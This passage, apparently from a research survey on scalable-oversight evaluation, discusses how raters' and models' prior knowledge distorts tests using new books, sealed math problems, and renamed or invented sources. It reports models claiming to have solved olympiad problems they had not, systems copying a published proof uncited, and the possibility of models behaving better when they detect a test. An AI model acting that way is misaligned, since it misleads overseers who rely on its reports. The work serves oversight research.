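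A rater may already have read a novel that was published after the model was trained. Even if the model never saw the text, it may know the author's earlier books, the real people in a memoir, or the theorem that a new proof builds on.

### Popular books of 2020

In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 models to summarize books and tested them on new ones, the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. The models summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and so on until one was left. The researchers paid two people to read each book, which took over 12 hours on average. Each reader wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other reader's on a scale from 1 to 7.

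Readers gave a 6 to over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to over 15%. They gave some human summaries the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. The test's problems remain, though the model is now long out of date.

One of the 40 books was *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy. A reader noticed that the model's summary included characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. The book was new, but the model had learned about its fictional world from older text. Someone who knew the trilogy but had not read the prequel might have trusted the summary more because of the familiar names.

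At least four other books on the list were set in existing fictional worlds. *Midnight Sun*, for instance, retells *Twilight* from another character's point of view, so a model that had learned the plot of *Twilight* had already learned much of this book's plot.

Nonfiction can raise the same problem because the events it describes may already be known. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, including Barack Obama's memoir, and all six were among the 11 whose summaries had the highest average ratings. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that fiction is harder to summarize. Prior knowledge of the events may have helped too, although one summary of the memoir never mentioned Obama's presidency.

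The people who rated summaries during training had not read the books. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, either a passage or a set of shorter summaries. This makes the study closer to a sandwiching experiment than most later work on books is, because non-readers supervised the model and readers graded the result. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any of the individual steps because errors built up from step to step.

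The non-readers could not detect some of those errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he wanted to marry her, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted to dance. Wu and colleagues did not count the errors the non-readers caught, so we cannot tell from the study how good the non-readers were at checking.

Raters can gain prior knowledge during the study itself. These raters usually worked through a book's opening passages in order, which saved time because they remembered what came before, but it meant they sometimes saw more context than the model did for the same task. Wu and colleagues called this "contamination" and listed the arrangement among their mistakes, though they did not expect it to have affected their conclusions.

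### Raters with and without the book

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) avoided this by hiring raters who never saw the books. They wanted new books because GPT-4 could complete several reference summaries from an older collection of classics after seeing only the opening words. They bought 100 books published within the previous year and searched online for summaries, but found only reviews.

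Four experienced proofreaders read GPT-4's summaries, highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about each problem, producing 1,193 annotations for about $3,000. They most often flagged missing information. For example, one summary mentioned "a mysterious man" without explaining who he was. When the proofreaders checked each other's annotations, they agreed that about 80% of the highlighted passages were confusing.

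Because these raters could not fill gaps from memory, they were well placed to judge whether a summary made sense to a newcomer. They could not judge its accuracy, so a coherent summary that named the wrong murderer would pass.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) checked the accuracy of model-written summaries of novels, so they needed annotators who knew the books. Paying people to read long novels for the study would have cost too much, and famous novels would have favoured the models. The researchers therefore recruited 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, and used 26 of those books, all published in 2023 or 2024. Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The annotators checked every claim with the text at hand. Checking the claims for each book took about 11 hours and cost $200, for a total of $5,200.

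| Model | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 11.3% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 11.5% |

The remaining claims were partly right or impossible to verify. The models are also outdated, but the study is still a good example of how prior knowledge can help. One annotator reported knowing immediately whether a claim was true and then struggling to find a quotation to support the verdict. Some annotators used facts from outside the book. One knew that *Wildfire* is the second novel in its series, which the book does not mention, and rejected a claim that it is the first.

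### Checking that the model does not know the book

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge 723 of the claims, from seven books, without giving it any text from the books. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of a judge's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.305 at identifying faithful claims and 0.167 at identifying unfaithful ones.

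A model could get scores that low by rejecting nearly everything it has no evidence for, even with some knowledge of the answers. The readers had marked 654 of the claims as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. Given those counts, the two scores imply that GPT-4 Turbo rejected about 80% of the unfaithful claims and 82% of the faithful ones. Its sensitivity (d′) was therefore about zero, as expected for a judge with no prior knowledge of the books. With only 69 unfaithful claims, though, the test could have missed a small amount of knowledge.

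The same calculation shows that the task is hard even for a judge that has the source. Claude 3 Opus, the best model judge, read the whole book for each claim. It wrongly rejected about 5% of the faithful claims but caught only about 59% of the unfaithful ones.

In 2024, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues made this kind of test harder to pass by guessing. For *NoCha*, people who had read recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and a very similar false one. A model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25% and calling everything true scores zero. GPT-4o, the best model in the original comparison, scored 55.8% with the full text, while people who had read the books scored about 97% on a sample.

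### Why these studies do not measure non-experts

Because the books were new, the FABLES and NoCha results are much better evidence of how well models handle long texts than results on classics would be. But they provide almost no evidence of how well people can supervise a model on a book they have not read. The FABLES annotators correspond to the experts who grade the results in a sandwiching experiment, and nobody filled the role of the non-expert.

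Researchers could easily add a test of people who have not read the books, because the readers' labels already exist. They could show these people the claims, give them a chatbot or ten minutes with the text, and count the errors they catch. The FABLES claims would be a poor choice if the researchers reported only accuracy, because someone who accepted all 723 claims would agree with the readers 90% of the time.

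Claims from NoCha would work better. If each non-reader saw one randomly chosen claim from each pair, along with a model's defence of it, anyone who accepted every claim would score 50%. The researchers would still need a no-source baseline.

### The 2025 US mathematical olympiad

New exams also provide fresh sources with known release dates. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave several models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Experienced olympiad contestants marked each proof out of seven.

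Every model available at the time of the exam scored below 5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released a few days later, scored about 25%. The models' answers almost always included a claim to have solved the problem, so a rater who believed that claim would nearly always have been wrong. Model graders could not replace the human markers because they gave scores up to 20 times too high.

These results were soon outdated. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Those problems were also new, so the models cannot have memorized the solutions. Fresh sources are useful because they can show that an improvement is real.

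As in FABLES, the marks came from experts, so they measure the models' work and not how well non-experts could check it.

### First Proof and its sealed answers

Solutions to olympiad problems spread online within days, but the mathematicians behind First Proof, a series of tests that began in 2026, keep their solutions secret until the models have answered. For the first batch, described in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they chose ten questions that had come up in their own research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that nobody had posted online. They published the questions with encrypted answers in early February and released the key on 13 February.

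They also tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one attempt per prompt. The best answers to two of the ten questions were correct or essentially correct. Comparing the models' answers with the literature showed that using unpublished material did not fully rule out prior knowledge.

| Question | What was already public | Best model answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability) | A very short proof sketch on the author's homepage | Cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof |
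| 5 (topology) | A paper whose proof has the same basic outline | Followed the outline, with gaps |
| 9 (algebra) | A 2024 paper on a simpler version | Essentially correct, by a different argument |
| 10 (computation) | A 2016 paper containing the main idea | Correct, and faster than the author's method |

Tamara Kolda, who contributed the tenth question, found the 2016 paper, which the model had not cited, only when she searched for the idea in the model's answer. She plans to borrow from the model's solution, but its improvement over hers was less original than it first seemed.

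Anyone could attempt the first batch, and there was no formal grading. Most outside submissions were "very convincing nonsense", according to Scientific American, and experts began to doubt several plausible ones almost as soon as the answers came out. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) included attempts at all ten questions. OpenAI thinks at least five are probably correct. It had believed its answer to question 2 was correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

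That reversal is a small example of the oversight problem. The question was new and the proof's checkers were capable, but they accepted a wrong answer until they could compare it with other people's work. Harvard FAS reports that some submissions were nearly impossible to vet, and that it was often unclear how much of the work humans had done. In *RMA* (2026), a later study of AI systems for research mathematics, experts graded first-batch solutions without knowing which system had written them. The study calls a result inconclusive unless all the experts agreed.

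### Formal grading in the second and third batches

For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran every system themselves. To keep the problems fresh, contributors agreed not to discuss them with any AI system except through a service that stored nothing. They then used that service to test the problems on several models. The organizers then dropped two candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten remaining problems, so the final set was probably harder for AI than a random sample of such problems.

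About 30 specialists graded the solutions, which were labeled with animal names instead of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. Solutions rated essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions counted as passes. A correct proof could not fail for bad citations alone.

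| | Second batch (June 2026) | Third batch (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems tested | 4 | 5 |
| Solved by OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Solved by ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solved by at least one system | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

ProofCouncil, a program from an academic team, calls several companies' models many times per problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026) counts six passes in the second batch, but First Proof (2026) implies seven, since it reports that the program solved two more problems in the third batch than in the second. OpenAI's model was GPT-5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October.

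A model can gain a lot from older work even when the exact question is new, as the second problem of the June batch shows. Richard Schwartz had recently solved a famous problem about how short a paper Möbius band can be. He rewrote the problem for a different kind of surface so that no system could simply quote his theorem. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

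Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two of them reused labels from his paper without citing it, and one of those two copied parts of its argument line by line. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results. The referees could recognize the borrowing because they knew the field, and one of them appears to have been Schwartz.

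One system solved a problem about random processes without such a close precedent. Its approach differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in geometry.

In October, the organizers began to penalize wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, an average of at least 0.5 counted as a solution, and declining to answer scored zero. Under a simplified version of this rule, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a system that is right with probability *p* expects

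> p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points for answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above one half.

A rule that systems withhold doubtful answers could help overseers, because the answers they did submit would be safer to believe. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of ten problems and solved three of the other five. Thus 60% of its submitted answers were correct, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of ten. This evidence, from October, is thin because Siege submitted only five answers.

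Citations improved but were still incomplete. Referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The fifth system, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none of the problems, and First Proof found major errors in all its submissions.

### Uncertain cutoffs

Whether a source is new to a model depends on the model's training cutoff, and outsiders have to rely on the developer for that date. Developers can also add newer text in later stages of training or update a model without changing its name.

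Even a recent book can easily predate a model's training cutoff. Some of the claims in FABLES concern *Yellowface*, a novel published in May 2023, and Anthropic gives August 2023 as the cutoff for Claude 3 Opus. The training data for Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model in the study, may therefore include discussions of the novel, or even the novel itself. The check without any text does not settle this, because the study ran it only on GPT-4 Turbo.

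Another comparison suggests that memory had little effect. OpenAI gave a training cutoff of September 2021 for GPT-4 and December 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo, but the two models' summaries were about equally faithful. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4 Turbo also received the books in much larger pieces.

Testing a model on a secret problem can reveal the problem to the company that runs the model. When Abouzaid and colleagues tested their first ten questions, they turned off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. Nothing suggests that either company trained on them. The team later switched to a service that stores nothing, so it no longer had to trust the companies not to train on the conversations.

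### What a model can guess or look up

A model or a rater can use genre conventions to answer questions about a book that neither has seen. In most romance novels, for example, the couple end up together, and in most detective stories the first suspect is innocent. The no-source baseline therefore matters even for a newly published book. Arbitrary details, such as who inherits the house, are harder to guess than the ending.

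Information about a novel often becomes public before the novel does, because publishers release descriptions months ahead and critics review advance copies. The reviews found for *BooookScore* avoided spoilers, but reviews on reader websites often don't. Searching for summaries on the day of the test also misses any that appeared in the training data and have since gone offline.

If a model can search the web, its training cutoff hardly matters, and the source must be absent from the internet on the day of the test. In the third batch of First Proof, three of the five systems could search, including GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil. Allowing search was reasonable for a test of what AI can do for mathematicians, who also search. In an oversight study, it would make it harder to tell whether a model had worked out an answer or found it online.

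### Raters who know the new source

Popular new books suited FABLES because it is easy to find people who have read them. In a study of non-experts, the 40 most popular books of 2020 would have been among the worst choices, since many participants would have read them or talked to someone who had. An obscure new novel is better for such a study, and an unpublished manuscript is better still. First Proof, by contrast, needs experts, because only a specialist can grade the proofs. Its referees often knew the related literature very well, though they had not seen the solutions before.

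A sandwiching experiment could have mathematicians from other fields check solutions that specialists have already graded. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does something similar with models in place of the mathematicians. Its answer key is the second-batch referee reports, which list 24 errors across 16 proofs.

That key leaves out every solution on which the referees disagreed and all the solutions from one error-prone system. Dropping disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes the proofs that are hardest to judge, so a non-expert's score on the rest could overstate how well they judge proofs.

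### The short life of a fresh test

Publishing the results of a test usually spoils it for later models. First Proof puts its problems, human solutions and referee reports online, so any model trained afterwards may have learned them. Models with web access can find them immediately. *Pseudo-Formalization* let its models search the web, so it had to block GitHub and First Proof's website and check which pages the models visited.

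Another team tried the third batch after its release, when the problems were still fairly new. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that the team removed the contributors' statements about their solutions, which could have given away the answers, and then ran its system offline. A second language model, rather than experts, graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs.

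Replacing a spoiled test takes a lot of skilled work. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. Each new batch also differs from the last, which makes progress hard to measure. The length limit and the scoring both changed between June and October, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two batches into one success rate. The rise from five to seven problems for OpenAI's model probably reflects a better model, but an easier second set could also explain it.

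Unsolved problems remain usable as test material for longer, because no answer exists to leak. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of unsolved conjectures. The supply of such problems is large, but models are solving them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that in October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems its model had attempted. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%.

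Graders have no human solution to compare with an answer to an open problem. Lean can do much of the checking, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The other proofs need expert readers. Within days of the release, Leech and colleagues counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired.

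## Renamed, altered and invented sources

New sources soon become familiar, so some experimenters make their own. They change the names or facts in an existing text, write documents about invented people, or use a program to generate a whole fictional world. The table lists these techniques by how much they change.

| Technique | Where the correct answer comes from | What raters can still use | What models can still use |
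|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing names | The original answer key, with the new names | A plot they recognize | A plot or wording they recognize |
| Changing facts | An answer key edited to match the new text | Memories that now mislead them | Memories that now mislead them |
| Writing new documents | The facts the writer started from | General knowledge and genre conventions | The same, plus familiarity with the style if a model wrote the text |
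| Generating a world from rules | A program that works it out | Logic and the meanings of words | The same, plus any practice on similar worlds |

### Replacing names

In 2021, Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in *Harry Potter*, including the villain, Voldemort, and gave the altered text to their book-summarizing model. Other characters are afraid to say Voldemort's name and call him "you-know-who". In its summary, the model replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", although he had a different name in the text.

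Replacing the names in a famous book leaves the nicknames, the plot and most of the wording unchanged, and any of these can be enough to identify it. GPT-4 could still identify the film from more than half of the renamed synopses described earlier. Human raters have the same clues, so one who knows the Harry Potter series will recognize an orphan at a school for wizards even if he has been renamed.

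If a model's summary uses an original name instead of its replacement, the model recognized the book, but this doesn't show how much of the summary came from memory. A model could also recall the whole plot and still use the new names correctly. Experimenters should therefore treat a restored name as a warning, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model didn't rely on memory.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, renamed thousands of people, places and organizations much more carefully. They followed four rules:

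- A new name fits the type of thing it belongs to, so a river still sounds like a river.
- Related names change together. If Vancouver becomes Metronis, then George Vancouver, the city's namesake, becomes Altheon Metronis.
- A new name gives no hint of the old one. Torioka would be a poor replacement for Tokyo because it still sounds Japanese.
- All dates move by the same number of years, in this case 39, so parents are still older than their children.

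Gu and colleagues also left out measurements, because a height of 8,848 metres identifies a mountain as Everest. Other clues were harder to anticipate. The element einsteinium kept its name because it is a common noun, and it would have identified Einstein on a page about him, so they removed such pages.

As a final check, the researchers told a model that each page described something real under a false name and asked it to guess the real subject. They dropped every page the model identified. This check cost $188, about half of what they spent building the whole collection. It was stricter than the later tests, in which nobody told the models about the renaming. A stronger model might still identify some of the remaining pages.

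### Changing facts

Renaming is meant to stop a model from using its memory, while changing facts lets the model use its memory but ensures that it no longer matches the source. The following example uses the race to the South Pole.

- **True:** Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911. Robert Scott arrived five weeks later and found a Norwegian flag.
- **Renamed:** Anders Lunde reached the Varn Plateau in December 1950. Philip Creer arrived five weeks later and found an Ostrian flag.
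- **Changed:** Robert Scott reached the South Pole in December 1911. Roald Amundsen arrived five weeks later and found a British flag.

The question is "According to the passage, who got there first?"

| How the model answers | True | Renamed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads | Amundsen | Lunde | Scott |
| Only remembers | Amundsen | No answer, or Amundsen | Amundsen |
| Reads unless it remembers an answer | Amundsen | Lunde | Amundsen |

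The true version cannot distinguish these three models. The renamed version shows which can answer from the text, and the changed version shows which answer from memory when it conflicts with the text. In all three versions the right answer is the first person mentioned, so a model could get full marks by picking the first name. A real test would need many such passages, some with the sentences in a different order.

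The two altered versions also measure different quantities. Suppose a model reads correctly 80% of the time, but answers a quarter of the questions from memory instead. Its memory is always right about the true version and always wrong about the changed one. If renaming blocks its memory completely, the scores are

> true: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 85%
>
> renamed: 80%
>
> changed: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%

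Changing the facts lowers the model's score by 25 points, although memory had raised the original score by only five. This larger drop makes changed facts a sensitive test of whether a model relies on memory, but the renamed version is the right one for measuring how far memory inflated a score. Memory can also lower a score. If the model's memory were right only 20% of the time, the model would score 65% on the true version, 15 points lower than if it had read every passage.

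Models sometimes answer from prior knowledge instead of from the passage they are given. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the answers in reading passages with other names, and the models of the time often still gave the original answers.

A changed fact can also contradict other parts of the source. In the South Pole example, the flag had to change along with the winner. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025. An article on Beethoven could then no longer say that the two might have met in 1787. If the experimenter misses such a passage, a careful reader will find two answers in the source and may lose marks for choosing the wrong one.

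### Writing new documents

A writer can avoid these contradictions by inventing the people and events from the start. *RepliQA* (João Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) is a test built on documents that people wrote about imaginary situations. Raters and models can't have read these documents before their release, but they can still guess from how news articles or company reports usually go.

Gu and colleagues combined new documents with renaming. They took about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, changed the names, and had a model turn the facts into encyclopedia pages. Because the new names meant nothing to the model, it could not add anything it remembered about the real subjects. Gu and colleagues then used a model to restore the real names in a second copy. This produced two collections of more than 6,000 pages with the same sentences but different names.

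Both collections have questions that combine facts from several pages. One question asks whom the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born is named after, and the answer is George Vancouver. The other collection asks the same question about Derek Veylan, and the answer is Altheon Metronis. In a second task, the model has to get from one page to another by clicking links.

Gu and colleagues subtract the score with invented names from the score with real ones and call the difference the *knowledge advantage gap*. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini. The question scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The navigation scores are the percentage of targets reached.

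| What the model could use | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Question and one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Question and repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Question and the right pages, among others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Navigation by links alone | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Navigation by links and page text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

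The first row is a baseline in which the model answered without any source pages. With invented names, its score was close to zero, so it could recall or guess almost none of the answers. With real names, it could answer some of the questions.

When GPT-5-mini had the right pages, real names gave it no advantage. Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, scored 9 to 10 points higher with the invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names lowered these models' scores by distracting them with memorized information.

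The gap was large when the model had to find the pages itself, but not all of it came from remembered answers. The search system also uses a language model, and it worked less well with unfamiliar names. Its top five results included 56% of the needed pages with real names and 45% with invented ones. In the navigation task, memory seems to have provided shortcuts. When GPT-5-mini could see only links and the names were real, in 48% of steps its written reasoning mentioned something it had not seen on any page.

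These results suggest that memorization matters less for a debater who has the full story than for a judge who has none of it or a model that has to search. The evidence is indirect, because short factual pages are very different from stories and the study included no judges.

### Generating a world from rules

Gong and colleagues use no existing facts at all. Their program, PhantomWiki, invents a new set of characters for each evaluation, in four steps:

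1. It generates family trees and makes some of the characters friends at random.
2. It gives each character a name, a date of birth, a job and a hobby.
3. It fills in fixed sentences to produce a short article about each character.
4. It builds questions from templates and works out every correct answer with a logic program.

One question might be "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The articles mention siblings and sons but not nephews, so the reader has to work out that relationship from several articles. The logic program has all the facts and a rule that defines a nephew, so it can find every correct answer without a human expert.

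The program takes about a second to create a world of 100 people and just under four hours to create a world of a million. An experimenter can therefore give every rater a different world, which prevents raters from passing on answers and models from memorizing them.

Gong and colleagues used fixed sentences because Llama 3.3 made factual errors when they tried it as a writer. Newer models can probably avoid such errors with enough checking. Gu and colleagues compared 798 facts with the pages GPT-5-mini wrote for SynthWorlds and found no contradictions.

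Raters can guess the answers to some questions even when the source describes an invented world. Some PhantomWiki questions ask how many brothers a character has, and a rater who always answered "one" would sometimes be right. Experimenters therefore still need a no-source baseline to measure how often guesses are correct.

Gong and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their method resists memorization. A developer cannot train a model on a world that doesn't exist yet, but could use the public generator to train it on thousands of similar worlds. The model would then have practised a task that most raters would be seeing for the first time.

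PhantomWiki also has no real-world counterpart, which makes low scores hard to interpret. With all the articles in its prompt, GPT-4o, now an old model, scored at most 51 out of 100 on worlds of 50 people. The reasoning may have been too difficult, or the model may have lacked the background knowledge it usually relies on. Comparing real and invented versions of the same world, as SynthWorlds does, helps distinguish these explanations.

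### Sentences in Lojban

Lojban is a constructed language with a grammar precise enough that a computer program can check whether a sentence follows it. One set of questions in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment showed two Lojban sentences and asked which was grammatical. They chose this topic because GPT-3.5 got such questions right about 75% of the time.

To make the questions, they generated random sentences and confirmed with a parser, a program that analyses grammar, that each was valid. They then shuffled the words and confirmed that the result was invalid. To take a simple example, "mi klama le zarci" means "I go to the market", but "klama zarci mi le" is ungrammatical because nothing follows "le", which roughly means "the".

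Very few people know Lojban, so raters bring almost no prior knowledge to these questions. They could still look for patterns, such as words that seem to belong together, but each of the 192 participants saw only one Lojban question and so could not learn from earlier ones.

A model, by contrast, may well have learned some Lojban grammar in training, because Lojban speakers have put a lot of text online. *ConlangBench* (2026), a translation test covering 21 constructed languages, includes 44,965 samples of Lojban but only 223 of Láadan.

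Lojban questions suit an experiment in which the model should know more than the rater. If neither should know the language in advance, the experimenter could invent a small one and give its rules only to the model. The rater would then depend on the model, as a judge does in a debate about a story that only the debaters can read. A program could still check the answers.

Even the parser's answers were open to dispute. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two experienced Lojban speakers review 48 questions made in the same way. One objected to 18, arguing that neither sentence was correct. The other, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, replied that speakers disagree about the rule in question and that the official answers were still clearly better.

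The two speakers also checked arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for both answers to each question. They agreed that 57% of the sentences were flawed, compared with 25% in a similar review of arguments about surgery. In both subjects, half of the arguments defended wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers cannot explain the difference. These 2023 models seem to have been much worse at explaining Lojban grammar than surgery. A rater who doesn't know Lojban would struggle to notice the flaws, and could easily accept a right answer for a bad reason.

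### Drawbacks of artificial material

Invented texts can be much simpler than real ones. A typical PhantomWiki article contains sentences like "The job of David is a farmer", and the questions are difficult only because they connect so many facts. A rater can check a claim about David's job at a glance, but deciding what a character in a story fears most may require weighing several scenes, and no logic program can supply the answer. Gu and colleagues criticize template-based worlds like PhantomWiki's as too simple to test reasoning in realistic settings. Their own pages read more naturally but also consist of separate facts.

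Models may also notice that a text is artificial. A collection of 50 nearly identical biographies looks like a test, and a model that recognizes a test might answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. This would make its accuracy in the experiment, and therefore the deference baseline, too high. Experimenters could ask the model after each task whether it thought the source was real, since asking beforehand could make it suspicious. They could then compare its accuracy on the sources it judged real with its accuracy on the rest.

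Changing facts in a passage can also lead to sensible doubt being penalized. A model that reads the altered South Pole passage might reply, "The passage says Scott, but Amundsen actually got there first." This is more useful than "Scott", but a strict marking scheme could count it as wrong. Similarly, a rater who rejects "Scott" knows the history but has marked a correct reading of the passage as an error. Experimenters can reduce the problem by asking what the passage says and providing a separate box for reporting suspected errors. They should also tell participants afterwards which facts were false, since people tend to believe statements they have seen before.

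Finally, raters lose the background knowledge they would use in real work. Suppose a model's summary of a medical record says a patient took 50 grams of paracetamol for a headache. Many adults would suspect an error without seeing the record, because a tablet usually contains half a gram. If the drug is velorin, which was invented for the experiment, nobody can tell whether 50 grams is a lot. PhantomWiki removes even everyday expectations by picking jobs and hobbies at random.

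Gu and colleagues separate knowledge about particular named things, such as when Barack Obama was president, from general knowledge, such as what a president does. Renaming removes most of the first kind and keeps most of the second, so it is a better choice than a fully invented world when the experimenter wants to know how well people would supervise ordinary work. A score from a fully invented world probably underestimates that ability, while a score on familiar material overestimates it.

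### An experiment with human raters

SynthWorlds and PhantomWiki tested only models, but the Lojban questions show that people can judge answers about unfamiliar material. In a 2018 study of explanations of AI decisions, Menaka Narayanan and colleagues asked people to check recommendations of food and medicine for imaginary aliens, so that their tastes and medical knowledge would not help them. None of these studies had people judge the same answers with real and invented names, so they do not show how much prior knowledge raises a rater's score.

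The paired pages in SynthWorlds would make such a comparison possible. Experimenters could give a model the real or the invented version of a page and have it answer questions. They could then show raters the answers without the page, with the names either unchanged or swapped, which gives four conditions.

| | Rater sees real names | Rater sees invented names |
|---|---|---|
| **Model saw real names** | Both can use memory | Only the model can |
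| **Model saw invented names** | Only the rater can | Neither can |

Within each row, the answers are identical except for the names, so any difference in the share of errors that raters catch comes from what the raters know. Comparing the rows shows what changes when the model can use its memory. Having raters also judge some questions before they see the model's answer would provide a no-source baseline for each set of names.

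Suppose raters catch 70% of errors when the names are real and 60% when they are invented. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 350 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, and more if several raters judge the same answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, that means about 3,500 judgements per condition, unless the experimenters include more of its wrong answers.

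Swapping the names would not always work. A model given the real names might add a name from its training data that appears nowhere in the collection, such as the country a city belongs to. That name would have no invented counterpart, and leaving it in could reveal the real subject to the rater. The experimenters could invent a counterpart, but they should not drop such answers, because they show most clearly that the model relied on its training data.
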